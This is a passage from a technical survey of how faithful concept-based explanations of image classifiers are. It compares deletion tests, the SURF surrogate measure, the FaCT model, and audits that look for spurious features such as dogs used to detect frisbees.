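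On artificial data with known concepts, individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in a concept, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

Whether blocks make an explanation simpler for a person depends on how one measures simplicity. The curve block is one concept instead of many, but a reader has to learn how its values correspond to orientations. Fel and colleagues show a block's values as colours on the image, so the nose and eyes have different colours in a block for rabbit faces. Such a map has a complexity of 1 under Kondapaneni and colleagues' measure, but it takes more effort to read than a heatmap that shows only where the face is.

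## What does an explanation lose when concepts are left out?

A short explanation, whether it consists of neurons, merged maps or sparse features, leaves out part of what the model computed. The bird benchmark cannot measure this loss because it scores agreement with experts. Faithfulness is the relevant kind of quality here. Researchers test it by deleting concepts and seeing how the output changes, or by trying to predict the output from the concepts alone.

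### Deleting concepts

Suppose an image's score for the class "waxwing" is 10, with 5 coming from the belly, 3 from the wing and 2 from a branch. A deletion test, such as the flipping test of Dreyer and colleagues, removes these concepts in ranked order.

| Ranking | Start | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly, wing, branch | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Branch, wing, belly | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

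The upper ranking makes the score fall faster, so it counts as more faithful. An insertion test restores the concepts in the same order instead of removing them.

Bhusal and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on FACE, their factorisation method that penalises changes in the model's predictions. They tracked accuracy instead of the class score, and took the area above the accuracy curve as the deletion score. When they varied the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50, both scores rose sharply up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off. The pattern was similar across two networks and three image datasets.

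Some of this rise may come from how the score is calculated. The deletion scores lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the area is measured over the share of concepts deleted. Suppose accuracy collapses as soon as the two most important concepts are deleted. With 5 concepts, the collapse comes after 40% of the deletions, so the area above the curve is about 0.60. With 25 concepts it is 0.92, and with 50 it is 0.96. The score rises steeply and then flattens at around 25 concepts, even though the model depends on two concepts each time.

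### Why deletion scores are hard to trust

A test that removes something from a network's input has to put another value in its place. No replacement is neutral, and the choice can decide which explanation scores best. For example, a model might compute 2a + b for an input with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting b to zero lowers the result by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 2, so b looks more important. But if the test adds the same amount of noise to each, a changes the result twice as much as b.

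Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Filling in zeros favours methods that use the input's value, while adding noise favours methods that use only the gradient. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a ResNet-50, and their ranking changed considerably with the fill-in. Someone could therefore choose a fill-in that favours a particular method.

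Insertion gave more stable rankings because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike normal photographs, which makes the stability worrying. The test produces such images because it starts with one that contains only fill-in. None of the existing fill-ins Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises related findings from two studies, ROAR and ROAD. ROAR showed that the drop after a deletion reflects both the importance of the deleted content and the network's reaction to a strange input, and retrained the network to separate the two. ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird.

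These studies deleted pixels, whereas FACE deletes concepts inside the network. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deleting concepts raises the same problems. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may create an internal state that no real image produces. They also cite earlier work that altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. For these reasons, they avoid deletion tests.

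Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that deleting only a few concepts from the earlier layers of FaCT, their classifier with built-in concepts, made its accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image and probably represent an average pattern that the model needs for any reconstruction. Deleting them ruins all predictions but reveals little about why an image got its particular label. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and their ranking of the remaining concepts still did better than the alternatives. A deletion test may therefore be more useful for comparing rankings of the same concepts than for interpreting the size of a drop in accuracy.

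### Predicting the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the model alone. It uses a surrogate, a formula that takes only the explanation and predicts the model's output:

predicted score of class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i × value of concept k in the image)

The network's final layer also computes each class score as a weighted sum, so a perfect explanation could match the score exactly. The explanation's formula is deliberately simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do. If getting from the concepts to the prediction takes a complicated calculation, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached that prediction.

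SURF measures the error in two ways. The score error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual class scores, over all classes. For the probability error, SURF converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences:

| Class | Model | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Waxwing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bohemian Waxwing | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
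| Song Sparrow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The differences in this invented example add up to 0.40, and the probability error is half of that, 0.20. The surrogate puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, although it still ranks the Cedar Waxwing first. An error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and an error of 1 means they don't overlap at all.

Two older methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, used more complicated surrogates. ICE finds concepts with NMF, rebuilds the network's activations from them, and passes the rebuilt activations through the final layer. ConceptSHAP trains a small extra network to rebuild the activations. Neither surrogate uses the importances the reader sees, so incorrect importances would go unnoticed.

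Kumar and Ahuja compared the three surrogates on explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect explanation consisted of the final layer's own weights. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows the probability errors.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
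| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate was insensitive to the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's gave the completely random explanation by far the best score. Only SURF's errors increased with the randomness. SURF's error on the perfect explanation was guaranteed to be zero because its formula has the same form as the final layer, so only the two random cases test it.

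ConceptSHAP's result also shows why SURF measures error in two ways. With the random explanation, ConceptSHAP's probability error was only 0.125, but its predicted class scores were off by 168 on average, compared with about 2 for the perfect explanation.

### Five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods for finding concepts. Their main test used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes, with five concepts per class. CRAFT, like ICE, is based on NMF. CDISCO uses another kind of matrix factorisation. MCD and its successor HU-MCD allow a concept to span several directions in the network's activations instead of one.

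| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, as there is no agreed error below which an explanation counts as faithful. But the last column shows that checking only the top class would be misleading, because five of the methods look good or nearly perfect by that measure.

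CRAFT's error of 0.878 is close to the 0.89 that a surrogate would get if it gave all 101 classes the same probability when the model gave one of them 90%. Yet CRAFT's surrogate usually puts the right class first. A likely reason for the high error is that the surrogate's predicted scores are too close together. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept, and nothing ensures that they are on the same scale as the class scores. This difference in scale may explain some of the error, but it can't explain all of it, because CRAFT also ordered the classes very differently from the model. The rank correlation was only 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the SAE, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change it.

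Another cause, Kumar and Ahuja suggest, is that CRAFT and several other methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. These concepts fit badly when the surrogate has to score, say, a chair as a possible piano. This matters more to a reader who asks why the model rejected "piano" than to one who only wants to know what supported "chair".

The SAE learned 505 concepts that all classes share, the same total as five per class. It also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, but its lead varied. On VGG11, an older network, its error was 0.567, not far below ICE's 0.616. On a model that estimates people's ages, the SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, a sizeable gap given that the model's estimates were themselves off by 5.14 years.

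Deletion tests and SURF can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-34 on everyday images, CRAFT's deletion score was 0.752 and ICE's was 0.484, where higher is better. Under SURF, ICE has the lower probability error. The two comparisons used different networks, images and numbers of concepts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a user choosing between CRAFT and ICE might pick a different method depending on which test they used.

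### More concepts do not always help

Kumar and Ahuja tested whether explanations become more faithful as they get longer by raising the number of concepts for each method and measuring both errors again. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO either improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two measures.

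For the methods in the last group, showing more concepts adds reading but makes the explanation little or no more faithful. As with the merged bird maps, a factorisation computes a new set of concepts each time. NMF also aims to reproduce activations rather than predictions. Bhusal and colleagues found that, of three methods, ICE reproduced the activations of their ResNet-34 most accurately but distorted its predictions the most, while FACE did the reverse. Sometimes the top class stayed the same but the other probabilities shifted. In other cases the top class changed too, and with CRAFT's reconstructions the network recognised only 40% of the trains it had previously classified correctly.

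MCD and HU-MCD improve steadily, but each of their concepts can cover several directions, so it may take more effort to understand than a single feature. Both methods also account for the rest of the model's activity with a residual that has no clear meaning. SURF ignores this residual because a reader could not use it.

Researchers have mostly set the number of concepts by convention. ICE uses 10, while CRAFT and an older method, ACE, use 25. Bhusal and colleagues also took 25 from earlier work for their main experiments. Kumar and Ahuja instead propose choosing the number at which SURF's errors level off, but this only works for methods whose errors do level off. Kumar and Ahuja did not include FACE among the seven methods they tested, so the evidence for using 25 concepts with FACE still comes from deletion and insertion.

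SURF also covers only the final layer. In earlier layers, the class score is not a simple weighted sum of the concepts, so the formula does not apply. SURF therefore can't be used to choose how many of the bird classifier's roughly 8,000 neuron maps to show, because they come from all of its convolutional layers.

### Scores that add up exactly

FaCT avoids this limit by changing the model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from layers whose combined effect on each image is a weighted sum. They placed an SAE between two of the layers, so that everything after it depends only on the SAE's concepts. Each class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the SAE is in an early layer. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the "school bus" score. Adding the SAE lowers the network's accuracy by less than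 three percentage points.

In such a model, one can calculate exactly what a short list of concepts leaves out. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that it took far fewer concepts to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a single class score than were active in the image. This makes sense, because the active concepts serve 1,000 classes and many of them matter little for any particular one.

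As with the coverage count, 80% here does not mean 80% of the final score, because evidence against the class can offset part of it. The contributions also can't be used to predict what would happen if a concept were missing, because the weights would change with the image.

A list of concepts for one class can also miss why the model chose that class over another. FaCT labelled a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys, sports shirts and limbs contributed to both scores. Suppose volleyball scored 10 and basketball 9, and these shared concepts contributed 8 points to each. They would account for 80% of the volleyball score but none of the one-point difference. To understand the mistake, a reader would need the concepts that contributed more to one score than to the other, which may be further down the list.

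### What a short list can hide

The omitted concepts may include the ones a developer most needs to know about. Dreyer and colleagues looked for such concepts in YOLOv6, a model that locates objects in photographs. Their method, L-CRP, extends CRP to such models. For each neuron, they measured the share of its positive relevance that fell outside the box around the object. A high share suggests that the model uses the neuron to recognise the surroundings.

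The model relied on features of dogs to detect frisbees. Painting the dog out of a photograph stopped the model from finding the frisbee. Switching off the neurons for dogs lowered the frisbee's score by about 6% in photographs with a dog but had no significant effect in photographs without one.

These are also deletion tests, so Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply. But the photographs without dogs serve as a control. If switching off the neurons had simply damaged the network, the frisbee scores should have fallen on those photographs too. The size of the effect is less certain. The 6% figure may underestimate how much the model relies on dogs, because it comes from switching off only three neurons in one layer, whereas painting out the dog affects every neuron that responds to it.

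Surfboards were a more extreme case. In some photographs, switching off three neurons that responded to people, out of 512 in the layer, made the model miss the surfboard. People appeared in 97% of the training images with surfboards, so the model had little opportunity to learn what a surfboard looks like on its own. Surfboards appeared in only 5% of the training images with people, so, as one would expect, switching off surfboard neurons had a weaker effect on the detection of people.

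Someone shown only the few most relevant neurons for a surfboard might see neurons for its outline and colour and conclude that the model recognises the board itself. The explanation would include neurons for people only if they ranked highly enough, but a neuron that ranks low on average can still determine the model's output for particular photographs.

### Audits and quick checks

How much an explanation can safely leave out depends on its purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper discusses explanations based on input features, but a simple bird example can show the same problem. Suppose a model gives "Cedar Waxwing" a probability of 0.6 if it detects yellow on the belly, the tail or both, and adds 0.3 for a black mask.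 The photograph shows all three features, so the probability is 0.9.

| Explanation | Probability with only this feature | Probability without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Black mask | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The belly scores higher on a test of sufficiency, which measures whether the listed features are enough to support the prediction. A test of comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers when the listed features are removed. The mask scores higher on that test, because the yellow tail can stand in for a missing belly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is right in general, and that the choice must depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. Their example is the notice stating the principal reasons for a refusal, which American lenders must send when they deny credit.

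The case for keeping many concepts is strong in an audit, because an auditor wants to know whether the model depends on anything it shouldn't, and a list of the strongest concepts cannot rule that out. The surfboard model would pass a check of its top few neurons if these showed only the board, and then fail to recognize a board lying alone on a beach.

The main objection to including every concept is that describing 512 neurons would take about 38 hours, at the rate estimated from the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues. Dreyer and colleagues calculated background shares for the 50 most relevant neurons of each class. But an auditor could calculate them for all 512 and inspect only the neurons with high values.

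This kind of filter finds only the problems it was designed to find. FACE's explanation of a hair-colour classifier suggests that the model identifies grey hair partly from facial features, perhaps because they indicate age. A background filter would miss this if the box enclosed the whole head. An auditor would need several filters and probably a random sample of the remaining neurons.

A quick check of one decision doesn't have to reveal every weakness of the model. Three concepts may be enough if they account for most of the score, particularly if the explanation also shows how much it leaves out.

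Even a list that covers a high percentage of the score can leave out a concept the decision depended on. Suppose a model reports a surfboard when the score is above 5, and a photograph scores 5.2, of which 0.4 comes from the person standing next to the board. A list without the person covers 92% of the score, but the remaining concepts add up to only 4.8, which is below the threshold. For a model like FaCT, whose contributions add up exactly, a better rule would be to keep adding concepts until those left out together contribute less than the margin by which the score passed the threshold. With several classes, the margin would be the top class's lead over the runner-up, and each concept would count by the difference between its contributions to the two classes. Explanations would then be longer for closer decisions.
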